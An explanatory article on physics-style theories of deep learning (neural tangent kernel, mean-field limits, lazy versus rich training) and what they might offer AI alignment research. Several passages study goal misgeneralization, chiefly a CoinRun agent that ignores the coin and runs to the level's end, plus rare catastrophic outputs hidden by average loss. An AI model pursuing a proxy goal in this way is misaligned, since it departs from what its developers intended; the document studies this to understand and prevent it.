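# Statistical-physics and effective theories of deep learning as candidate theories for AI alignment

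## What a physics-style theory of learning is and what alignment would ask of it

Physics-style theories of deep learning describe mathematically how neural networks learn, using methods from the physics of gases, magnets and other systems with very many parts. They predict, for example, how fast a network's error falls during training and how the error depends on the network's size. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend for them. A system acquires whatever aims it has largely through training, so a theory of training might help alignment researchers. Researchers developed most of these theories for other purposes, though, and it is far from obvious that the theories can help with alignment.

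### Networks, weights and loss

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the brightness of every pixel and puts out a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Between input and output lie one or more hidden layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ. For a whole layer at once this reads

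x′ = φ(Wx + b),

where x holds the outputs of the previous layer, W is the table of weights and b holds the constants. The values x′ in the hidden layers are the hidden activations. The number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. A property of the input that the hidden activations represent, such as the presence of pointed ears, is a feature.

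Training adjusts the weights to push down the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on average over data. The standard procedure is gradient descent. It starts from random weights, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − γ∇L(w).

Here L is the loss, ∇L its slope with respect to every weight, and γ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of the training examples. Developers want a low error on new examples, but they cannot measure that in full, so they minimise the error on the examples they have. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2019) defines the target as the expected error on an input drawn from the same source as the training data. That condition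 is harmless for sorting photographs, but it matters a good deal for a system that will meet situations absent from its training.

The designer of a neural network chooses the data, the architecture and the learning rate rather than setting the weights by hand, and these choices shape the network only through training. In an interview with the AI company Imbue, Berkeley researcher Daniel Kunin contrasted this with civil engineering, where the designer of a bridge designs the bridge itself. A theory of learning would connect the designer's choices to the trained network.

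### The method, as it works for a gas

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many to track individually, but physicists can still predict its pressure. In a cubic box with sides of length L, a molecule of mass m bouncing between two opposite walls at speed v strikes a given wall once every 2L/v seconds. Each strike delivers a momentum of 2mv, so the average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the forces from N molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure, P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where V is the volume of the box and the angle brackets mean an average over molecules. Temperature T is proportional to this average, with m⟨v²⟩ = kT for a constant k. Substituting this gives PV = NkT, the ideal gas law, which chemists write as PV = nRT.

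In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the ideal gas law to explain why they study infinitely large networks. Physicists derive the law by assuming infinitely many particles, keeping only a few aggregate quantities and predicting what a typical sample will do. The law still accurately describes real samples of gas, which have finitely many particles. Modern networks have hundreds of billions of weights, and tracking each one is about as hopeless as tracking each molecule in a gas.

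Typical-case prediction works for gases because pressure is self-averaging, meaning it takes nearly the same value in every large random instance, so the average describes each one. Formally, a quantity is self-averaging if the ratio of its variance to its squared mean goes to zero as the system grows. For a sum of N independent contributions of similar size, the relative fluctuation shrinks as 1/√N. For a litre of air, this is less than one part in a hundred billion.

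When physicists apply the method to networks, neurons or weights take the place of molecules, and the aggregate quantity is usually the loss. Unlike a gas, a network learns from a particular dataset, which stays fixed while the weights move. Bahri and colleagues treat the training error as an energy landscape over the weights, with the data as "quenched disorder", the physicist's term for randomness fixed before the system starts to move. The model for this is the spin glass, a magnet whose atoms pull on one another with random, fixed strengths. Theorists then average over possible datasets as well as random initial weights. If the loss self-averages, two large networks with different starting weights and different samples of the same kind of data will end up with nearly equal loss, and one calculation covers both.

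The two networks may still differ in other respects. A quantity that depends on a few weights, or on the response to one unusual input, may vary widely between networks whose losses match to several decimal places. A theory therefore has to show case by case whether a quantity self-averages.

### From Hopfield to learning mechanics

This line of work goes back to *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), which described a network of simple, equivalent neurons that recovers a whole stored memory from a sufficiently large part of it. Hopfield presented memory as a collective property of the network, only weakly sensitive to the failure of individual parts. Three years later, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky used spin-glass theory to work out how many memories such a network can hold. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics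 with Geoffrey Hinton (*Learning About Learning*, 2026).

Hopfield had given a rule for setting a network's weights. In 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner asked instead how many settings of the weights would store a given set of patterns. Each pattern rules out some settings, so the volume of acceptable ones shrinks as patterns are added, and it typically vanishes at a critical number of patterns. Mézard's *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) shows that in the simplest case, a network with N inputs has a capacity of 2N patterns when N is large. The method also yields the typical number of networks that make a given number of errors.

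Her approach led to the teacher-student models of the 1990s. The theorist fixes the weights of one network, the teacher, and uses it to label random inputs. A second network, the student, learns from these examples. Since the theorist knows the right answer, they can calculate the student's typical error on new inputs as a function of the number of examples. In 1990 Géza Györgyi found a model in which the student passes abruptly from poor to good generalization as the number of examples grows, a phase transition of the kind that turns water into ice.

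According to Carleo and colleagues' *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), this research peaked in the early 1990s and had rather little influence on practitioners, because most learning theorists wanted worst-case guarantees, which hold for every possible distribution of inputs. From about 2010, networks with far more weights than training examples began to win competitions, and in 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that these networks could learn completely random labels without error. A bound that depends only on what a network can fit is therefore uninformative for them, even though they generalise well when trained on real labels. Explaining that generalisation required accounting for real data and the course of training, and typical-case methods were suited to this.

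Physicists returned to the subject in large numbers. In 2014 Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of a simplified deep network exactly, and in 2018 Jacot and colleagues did much the same for an infinitely wide network. Progress since then has been partial. At the end of 2019 Bahri and colleagues still called the field "far from any such mature theory", and in *Neural networks* (2023) Gabrié and colleagues described the dynamics of learning algorithms as "only minimally understood".

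The 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues, published in April and revised in November, is the most confident statement of the programme to date. They propose the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that describes the dynamics of training through coarse aggregate statistics and makes quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. They ask that the theory be mathematical, that its calculations start from first principles and closely match experiment, that its approximations be well tested, and that it eventually be useful across machine learning.

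They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Simplified networks exist whose training theorists can solve exactly, and they show behaviour that also turns up in realistic ones.
- Taking width or depth to infinity makes networks tractable and has exposed distinct regimes of learning.
- Some aggregate measurements obey simple laws. The best known is the scaling law, by which loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute.
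- Theory can separate the effects of training settings from one another, so that a learning rate found on a small model also suits a large one.
- Different networks behave alike. Image generators with different architectures, for example, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

These do not all carry the same weight. The scaling laws and the similarities between networks are mostly unexplained observations. The authors concede that no framework can yet reliably predict a scaling law's exponent in advance, and that how similar two networks' representations appear depends heavily on the measure used. These regularities are a reason to think that a theory is possible, while the exact solutions, the limits and the rules for training settings are closer to being parts of one.

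The paper makes a modest case for safety. A better understanding of AI systems could help regulators. It could also give a firmer basis to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, for instance by showing when a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The paper also argues that a theory humans can follow would give them a starting point for overseeing AI systems. It assigns the study of a model's goals to a different level, a kind of psychology. LawrenceC, who reviewed the paper for the Alignment Forum in *Quick paper review*, considers it "more of a manifesto" than a neutral assessment and sees no hope that learning mechanics will reveal which algorithms a particular network has learned, let alone help audit one.

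### What alignment would ask

Alignment researchers want to know which objective a trained system pursues, how it will behave in situations unlike those in its training, and how likely it is to take a rare but disastrous action. They cannot infer any of these from a low loss alone.

The trouble with the first is easiest to see in a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in every training level lay at the far right, against a wall. The agent learned to play well, but when the researchers placed the coin at random, it generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the right-hand end. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its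 skill in a new setting but uses it to pursue a different goal, as this one did.

Others have reproduced the result. In Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent also ran to the end and typically ignored coins in the middle of the level. In a rerun in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate alone would have misled anyone who used it to infer the agent's goal, because it might pass for moderate skill at fetching coins.

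On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn exactly the same reward, so a theory could predict that reward exactly without distinguishing the two objectives. A theory of which solution training settles on when several fit the data equally well could distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues think that this depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution they favour before any data comes in, and they expect agents to pick up proxies that are simpler or easier to learn than the intended goal. Data also matters, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper, argues more generally that alignment needs a theory of how data shapes a network's internal structure and its generalisation, because most current alignment techniques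 work by shaping the training data. Explaining which solution a network learns is the most promising opening for physics-style theories, since several of them predict what a network learns first or which of many solutions it tends to learn.

Any such prediction needs a definition of an objective. Langosco and colleagues give a behavioural one. They compare how probable the agent's actions would be under a system that optimises some reward function, averaged over many candidate functions, with how probable they would be under a policy that optimises nothing in particular. If the first probability is higher on average in the new environment but the agent earns little reward there, it counts as pursuing the wrong goal. Bayes' rule can then be used to rank the candidates, since the probability of a reward function R given the behaviour τ is proportional to P(τ | R) × P(R). They did this calculation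 in a small grid world. A more realistic way to get P(τ | R) would be to train a new agent on every candidate reward, but that is intractable. The method also requires observing the agent in the new environment, whereas a theory of training would ideally predict R beforehand.

Most of these calculations assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which may not hold in new situations. They also rely on averages, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer to one request in a million, with a loss of 10 on that request and 2 on all others. The average loss rises by 0.000008, too little to notice on a training curve.

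For each theory, we can therefore ask what inputs it needs, what it predicts, how well the prediction has been checked against real networks, and whether anything in its output refers to an objective. Gardner's calculation does well on most of these questions. It takes the number of weights and a statistical description of the patterns and predicts a sharp capacity, and good algorithms come up to that limit in the simplest case. But its output is a count of patterns and a volume of weight settings, neither of which refers to an objective that a network might pursue.

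## The neural tangent kernel, and whether a network with fixed features can acquire a goal

Gardner's calculation does not determine which of the acceptable weight settings training would reach. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) solved the training of very wide networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. They proved that the NTK stays fixed during training when the width is infinite, which turns learning into a problem that statisticians already knew how to solve. But the hidden features also stay fixed, and a network that never changes its features seems a poor model of one that acquires a goal.

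### From a Taylor expansion to kernel regression

Write f(x; w) for the network's output on input x when its weights are w, and w₀ for the random weights at the start. As long as training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the output accurately:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

Here ∇f(x; w₀) lists how strongly the output on x responds to each weight. The expansion is linear in the weights but can depend on x in a complicated way. The entries of ∇f(x; w₀) act as features of the input, one per weight. The starting weights fix these features, so training changes only their coefficients.

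Now take one gradient step on a single example x′ whose correct answer is y′, with loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The weights move by −γ(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′; w₀), where γ is the learning rate. Inserting this into the expansion shows that the output on any other input x changes by

−γ (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀).

K is the NTK, the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at two inputs. A training step on one cat photograph also raises the "cat" score of a second if K is large for that pair, and leaves the second score unchanged if K is zero.

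With N training examples and very small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, the output on x obeys

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Because K does not change, this equation is linear and has an exact solution. At the end of training the network fits every example, and its output on a new input is

f(x) = f(x; w₀) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

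The coefficients αᵢ solve N linear equations, one for each training example. This is kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example.

### Which errors disappear first

The kernel values for all pairs of training examples, divided by N, form an N × N table. Each eigenvector of this table, called a mode, is a pattern of errors across the examples that keeps its shape as it shrinks. The error in a mode with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−λt), so modes with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. At t = 5, a mode with λ = 1 keeps 0.7% of its initial error, while a mode with λ = 0.01 keeps 95% and reaches 0.7% at about t = 500.

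Large eigenvalues usually belong to smooth patterns and small ones to fine detail, so a wide network learns the broad outline of a function before the detail, a tendency called spectral bias. Jacot and colleagues point out that this is a reason to stop training early, since the patterns learned slowly are often the noisy ones.

"Neural Tangent Kernel: Convergence and Generalization in Neural Networks" tests the prediction that a wide network's error along each eigenfunction of the kernel shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to an almost constant function, so a wide network learns the average answer about 42 times as fast as the first distinction between digits. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 were then trained towards a target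 that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenfunction. The wider the network, the more closely it followed the predicted exponential curve.

### Why the hidden features stand still

Counting powers of the width explains why K stays fixed. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(uᵢ · x),

whose initial weights aᵢ and uᵢ are random and of order one. A sum of n terms with random signs grows as √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at order one. The same factor appears in the slope of the output with respect to each uᵢ, and training therefore moves each uᵢ, and with it the neuron's activation, by only about 1/√n. That shift passes through the factor 1/√n once more on its way to the output, so each neuron contributes a change of about 1/n. Gradient descent pushes all n contributions in the same direction, and together they change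 the output by order one. In a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, each activation moves by about 1% while the output changes completely.

Jacot and colleagues proved the same rate for networks of any depth with a smooth nonlinearity. The kernel is an average over neurons, so in very wide networks its random fluctuations become negligible and it depends only on the architecture and the spread of the initial weights. In one of their experiments, 200 training steps visibly enlarged the kernel of a network of width 500 but barely changed that of a network of width 10,000.

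Theorists call this kind of training lazy. It results from the choice to scale the output by 1/√n. Dividing the output by n instead produces a different infinite-width limit, in which features change during training. Yang and Hu proved that, under fairly general conditions, a limit with a fixed kernel cannot also learn features.

### How well the theory predicts

For lazy networks, the theory can predict the average error on new examples from the kernel's eigenvalues and the share of the target function in each mode. In the simplest version of the calculation, a model trained on N examples recovers on average a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of a mode with eigenvalue λ, where κ is the value that makes the fractions add up to N. Modes with large eigenvalues account for most of this total. Simon and colleagues report that such predictions closely match experiments for arbitrary target functions. Linearized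 models also reproduce scaling laws and double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows.

Real networks usually do better than their kernels. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, calculated the exact kernel of a convolutional network, the standard type for images, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It came within 6% of the matching finite network. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, went much further by spreading the work over many machines and enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images. Their paper collects these test accuracies:

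| Task and network | Infinite-width kernel | Finite network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten-layer "Myrtle" network, altered copies added | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, simpler network, small learning rate, no penalty on large weights | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10, simpler network, large learning rate and a penalty | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), no altered copies | 44.7% | 43.1% and 45.39% (two architectures) |

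The best kernel on CIFAR-10 still makes more than twice as many errors as the finite network. But in the second row, a finite network trained gently has no advantage over its kernel, and on Tiny ImageNet the two perform equally well. On one molecular screening task, the kernel beat comparable finite networks. Adlam and colleagues did not attempt the full ImageNet benchmark, whose larger images would need 2,401 times as much computation per example as CIFAR-10, so the comparison on hard image tasks is incomplete.

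A difference in accuracy at one dataset size could be a matter of tuning. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore compared how fast the errors of networks and their kernels fall as data grows. They found realistic settings in which finite networks have markedly better scaling exponents than their kernels. The exponent matters more than the gap at any one dataset size. If one error falls as the square root of the amount of data and another as the fourth root, a hundredfold increase in data divides the first by 10 and the second by about 3. They also measured the kernel of real networks during training and found that it kept changing through most of the process, which contradicts the theory's assumption that the kernel stays fixed.

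Simon and colleagues attribute the kernel's need for extra data to its fixed features. When the right answer depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, a network that learns features can turn its first-layer weights towards those directions and ignore the rest. A kernel still has to spread its learning over all the directions its initial features cover.

### The argument from frozen features

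The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right-hand end of the level rather than to pursue the coin. To pursue the coin, a network has to represent the coin's position and use it to choose actions across levels that look quite different. On this view, a goal consists of such internal variables, and training has to build them, because random initial weights would supply them only by luck. In the NTK limit, training does not change the hidden activations on any input, so the theory leaves out how training builds these variables, which is the process alignment researchers most want to understand.

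The same fact rules out most transfer learning, in which a network that has learned one task learns a related one from little data. If training on the first task leaves K unchanged, the network starts the second task with a different output function but the same features it had before training. Pretrained language models, however, do learn related tasks from little data.

Some alignment researchers have objected that a feature need not be a single neuron, since interpretability researchers often find features in combinations of many neurons. Jacot and colleagues also note that tiny changes in many neurons have a "significant collective effect". Some combinations do change during training. If n activations each shift by about 1/√n, the shifts form a vector of length about one, and a probe aligned exactly with that vector would measure a change of order one. But the whole vector of activations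 has a length of about √n, so the similarity of the hidden activations h on two inputs, measured as h(x) · h(x′)/n, can change by at most about 1/√n, and the directions in which activations vary most barely change. The combinations that do change account for the change in the network's output, but they give later training no new feature to use, because K has not changed.

A more damaging objection is that a fixed kernel can still fit any behaviour. Jacot and colleagues proved that the equations for the coefficients αᵢ always have a solution when the inputs are distinct and of equal length and φ is not a polynomial. A kernel agent could therefore learn to steer towards the coin in every training level. Langosco and colleagues define a goal only in terms of an agent's actions, so by their definition this agent could have a goal. A small calculation shows that it could even have the wrong one.

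Suppose an agent has two fixed features, each equal to +1 or −1. One, c, tracks the coin and the other, r, tracks the end of the level, and the correct output is c. If the two always agree in training, gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of ½, and more training of the same kind leaves the weights equal. If r is scaled to be twice as large, it supplies four fifths of the output, and the agent will follow it when the two disagree. Suppose instead that the features are equal in size but independent of each other in 2% of the training levels. The kernel then has one mode with eigenvalue 1.98, corresponding to the sum of the features, and another with eigenvalue 0.02, corresponding to their difference. At t = 5 the weights on c and r are 0.55 and 0.45, and they don't reach 0.99 and 0.01 until around t = 200.

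Kernel theory can predict which of two objectives an agent will follow when both earn the same reward, and how much varied data it takes to correct the choice. This is consistent with the direction of Langosco and colleagues' finding that a small share of varied levels helps a great deal. But the calculation assumes the two features and their sizes. In a real agent, training produces the features from raw pixels, and one would need to predict their relative size. The frozen-feature argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A network with fixed features can behave as if it had a goal, but NTK theory cannot explain how a network comes to represent one.

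### Is the optimizer to blame?

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that frozen features do not cause the kernel's weakness. In this view, an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature that training could build, and the final layer only has to give more weight to the useful ones. Sernau proves that for any change to the distribution of hidden neurons, some change to the final weights has the same effect.

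The accompanying experiment used small transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained on web text. Sernau replaced their feedforward blocks with several alternatives and compared the final loss. A kernel version based on plain gradient descent did worse than an ordinary block with frozen features. Neither could learn features, so feature learning cannot explain the difference. A second kernel version closely matched the frozen block. It imitated Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Sernau leaves to future work the decisive test of whether this second kernel can match a block that does learn features.

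The optimizer, then, explains part of the gap. The learning-rate results in the table also point to training settings as part of the cause. The argument that infinite width makes feature learning unnecessary is much weaker, because a feature can be present in the layer and still take an enormous amount of data to pick out. Suppose that a fraction p of the frozen features give the right answer on every input and the rest give random answers of +1 or −1. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest final weights that fit the N training examples. On a new input, the resulting model outputs only a fraction

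pN / (pN + 1 − p)

of the correct value. If one feature in a million is right, a thousand examples recover 0.1% of the correct output, and it takes a million to recover half. On a rough count, a feature that needs C bits to specify turns up among random ones with frequency 2^(−C), so each additional bit doubles the data required. Whatever detects a coin in an image would need a great many bits.

Sernau's proof also concerns what the final layer can express and the points where training can stop. It does not show that the two ways of training reach the same solution when several fit the data equally well. In CoinRun, the goal the agent pursued depended on which of those solutions training reached.

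### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear process

Kernel theory is more likely to apply when training starts from useful features, as in fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The Taylor expansion doesn't require w₀ to be random, so one can set w₀ to the pretrained weights and calculate the gradients there. This gives the empirical NTK, whose features reflect what the model has already learned.

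Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model that predicts hidden words. They gave it 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label, and used prompts to turn each task into filling in a blank. After a film review, for instance, the model might read "It was" followed by a blank, and its answer depended on whether it assigned a higher probability to "great" or "terrible".

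They first asked whether kernel regression could replace fine-tuning, and counted a task as solved if the kernel reached 90% of the fine-tuned model's score. It solved 12 of the 14. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% and the fine-tuned model 89.0%. Equal scores could still come from different processes, so Malladi and colleagues added two tests of the training itself:

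- The linear expansion around the pretrained weights, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel had to stay similar before and after, with an average relative distance below 2.0.

Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed, but neither of the hand-set thresholds is strict. Recovering half of an improvement still allows substantial nonlinear change, and a relative distance of nearly 2 is a large change in a kernel that is supposed to be fixed. "Close to linear" describes the best cases fairly but overstates how linear the rest are.

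The kernel tended to fall further behind fine-tuning when the prompt was minimal or missing. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon, it scored 56.0% against 80.3% for fine-tuning. Without prompts, it trailed by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap with a prompt had been 3. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the prompt makes the task a special case of what the model did in pretraining, and pretrained models come ever closer to solving it without further training as they get wider, then fine-tuning becomes linear with fixed features as width grows. Such a model needs to change only slightly during fine-tuning because it can already nearly solve the task.

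Simon and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 paper by Ren and Sutherland as evidence that fine-tuning a language model is a nearly linear process. If so, the kernel might describe post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. The model's features, including any that represent aims or characters, would come from pretraining, and post-training would change how strongly each one affects the output. The leading modes of the empirical NTK would show which distinctions the model learns fastest from new examples.

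Such a theory would have an unusual advantage for alignment because the formula for f(x) applies to any particular input, whereas forecasts of average test error assume that new inputs resemble the training data. A developer could take a prompt quite unlike the fine-tuning examples, calculate K between it and each example, and predict the fine-tuned model's answer before training. For an agent like the one in CoinRun, the test input would be a level with the coin in the middle. The developer would still need to know which inputs distinguish one objective from another, since each prediction would cover only the input chosen.

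Malladi and colleagues studied classification with a few dozen examples and one fairly small model, but developers post-train on far more data and often use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs become its training examples, so even with a fixed kernel, nobody could list the examples in advance. One would have to simulate the model's outputs and its updates together.

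The choice of optimizer can also make the kernel description fail. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for the early stage of Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients, but they note a concurrent result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam training in general when batches are large. In one of their tasks, sorting news by topic, the kernel performed well but fine-tuning with Adam failed the linearity test. They suspect that the search for the best learning rate chose a large value. A developer who tunes for performance may therefore leave the linear regime without noticing.

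The theorem guarantees linear fine-tuning only where the pretrained model can nearly do the task already, and the experiments match it only loosely. On one paraphrase-detection task, the model started close to random, yet fine-tuning often passed both tests. On two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, the model started much better than random, but the kernel still did poorly. The theorem suggests that post-training is more likely to be linear when it brings out an existing tendency than when it instils a new objective, but a model's starting score is not enough to determine which case applies. Some fine-tuning runs also change a model's behaviour abruptly, which a sum of decaying exponentials cannot reproduce.

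### Tracing an output to training examples

In the formula f(x) = f(x; w₀) + Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), each term αᵢK(x, xᵢ) is one training example's contribution to the output on x. This gives a way to do data attribution, which is finding the training examples responsible for a particular output. Simon and colleagues list data attribution among the practical tasks that theory has begun to help with. If a fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, a developer could rank the fine-tuning examples by their terms and read the highest-ranked ones.

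The size of a term does not measure the effect of removing its example. Two identical examples have equal terms, but deleting one leaves the network's output unchanged because the other's term doubles. One can find the effect of a deletion by solving the equations for αᵢ again without the deleted examples, which doesn't require retraining the network. The difficulty is the size of the kernel, whose table has N² entries. Adlam and colleagues needed about 100 terabytes of disk space to store it for their largest calculation, which used five million examples.

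This kind of attribution is only as accurate as the linear approximation, so it best suits short fine-tuning runs. It cannot trace an answer back to the pretraining data from which the model learned its features, because the kernel changes during pretraining.

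## Infinite-width limits in which networks learn features

Features do change during training in the mean-field limit, which several groups worked out in 2018. It comes from dividing the output of a network with one hidden layer by the width n rather than by √n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(uᵢ · x).

The output is now an average over neurons. It starts close to zero because the random terms cancel. The weights have to move by an amount of order one before the output changes much, and moving uᵢ that far changes which inputs the neuron responds to. The smaller factor also shrinks the gradients, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n.

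### Neurons as particles

An average over neurons doesn't depend on which neuron has which weights, only on what fraction of them has each setting. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, therefore treat the weights θ = (a, u) of each neuron as the position of a particle in a gas, and describe the network by the density ρ(θ) of particles. Write σ(x; θ) for a φ(u · x), the output of one neuron. Expanding the average squared error gives

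L = E[y²] + (2/n) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where E is the average over data, V(θ) = −E[y σ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[σ(x; θ) σ(x; θ′)]. V is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the correct answer y, so it attracts neurons to useful settings. U is high for two neurons with similar outputs, so it pushes them apart. As the width grows and the steps shrink, gradient descent follows the mean-field equation

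∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(θ′) dθ′.

Ψ is the potential for a single neuron, which moves in the direction −∇Ψ, where Ψ decreases fastest. The divergence ∇· ensures that the number of neurons is conserved, since any that leave one region of weight space must enter the region next to it. Substituting the definitions gives Ψ(θ) = −E[(y − f(x)) σ(x; θ)]. Neurons therefore drift towards weights whose output correlates with the remaining error, y − f(x), and Ψ flattens as the network improves.

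*Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) derives an equation for the network's output in which the error at one input changes the output at another through a kernel, just as the NTK, K, does in the lazy limit. Unlike K, this kernel depends on the neurons' current parameters, so it changes during training. The paper also shows that the output of a finite network deviates randomly from the limit by an amount of order 1/√n during training, and that under certain conditions these deviations shrink to order 1/n if training continues long enough. When networks were trained to reproduce the energy of a spin-glass model with up to 25 inputs, the error fell with width as predicted.

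The loss is a convex function of ρ, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Training can still fail to reach one, because neurons move continuously. If they start in two separate clusters and the best arrangement has more of them in the first, none can jump over from the second. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) showed that an infinitely wide network converges to the global minimum if its initial weights are diverse enough. Mei and colleagues obtained a similar guarantee by adding random noise to each step, which lets neurons diffuse from one region to another.

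Mei and colleagues also tested the equation by training 800 neurons to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions that had the same centre but different spreads. The useful feature is a point's distance from the centre, and by symmetry the theory only has to track the lengths of the weight vectors. The predicted distribution of lengths closely matched histograms from the network at several stages of training. Mei and colleagues stress that such examples are unrealistic. For photographs, nobody can write down V and U, since both are averages over a data distribution known only through samples.

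### Switching between lazy and rich training

The factor 1/√n equals √n × 1/n, so the NTK scaling is the mean-field scaling with the output multiplied by √n, which is 100 for 10,000 neurons. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the important factor is this multiplier, and that increasing the width is only one way to make it large. If the output of almost any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a constant α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output. For large α, they stay so close to their starting point that the Taylor expansion remains accurate, and training is called lazy. Training is called rich when features change substantially.

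They tested this on VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, with the CIFAR-10 photographs. They subtracted the initial output so that every run started from zero, raised α from 1 to ten million, and divided the loss by α² to keep the runs comparable. The architecture, data and learning rate stayed the same. Accuracy dropped significantly as α grew and then levelled off, as expected if the network were approaching its linear version.

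In a second comparison, a widened VGG-11 scored 61.7% in its lazy form and 89.7% when trained normally. Frozen features do not explain the whole gap. The lazy network fitted only 61.0% of its training examples, because the eigenvalues of its kernel were so spread out that many modes hardly moved, and other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%. The learning rates also differed, so the first experiment is cleaner evidence that a multiplier alone can switch the regime.

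Simon and colleagues reproduce a small example that makes the switch easier to see. A student network with 200 neurons learns from a teacher with three neurons, on two-dimensional inputs. With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow and turn until they cluster around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the loss still falls but the weights barely move.

The regime can also determine which objective an agent follows. In the earlier example, the agent's features for the coin, c, and the end of the level, r, always agree in training. With r twice as large as c, the lazy agent took four fifths of its output from r. The rich agent instead has a separate linear neuron for each feature, with an input weight and an output weight that both start at 0.01 and both train. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the pair grows almost exponentially at first, and the pair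 for r grows twice as fast as the pair for c. Both agents reach zero training loss, but r supplies 99.3% of the rich agent's output and c only 0.7%.

### Deeper networks

Networks with several hidden layers offer more ways to scale the weights and learning rate with width. Yang and Hu (2020) classified a large family of these in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They write the weights in layer l as n^(−aₗ) wₗ, where n is the width, draw the initial value of each trainable entry of wₗ at random with variance n^(−2bₗ), and train with a learning rate proportional to n^(−c). The exponents aₗ, bₗ and c define a parametrization, a rule for changing these settings as the network widens.

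Many choices are useless because the activations or outputs grow without limit as n increases, or because the output never changes. For the rest, Yang and Hu calculate a number r (different from the feature above) such that training changes each activation in the last hidden layer by about n^(−r). Stability requires r to be at least zero. If r = 0, the features still change at infinite width. If r is positive, they stay fixed in this limit and the output follows a fixed kernel, as in the NTK parametrization, where r = ½. Every stable parametrization in which the output changes therefore has a limit that either learns features or behaves as a kernel method, but not both.

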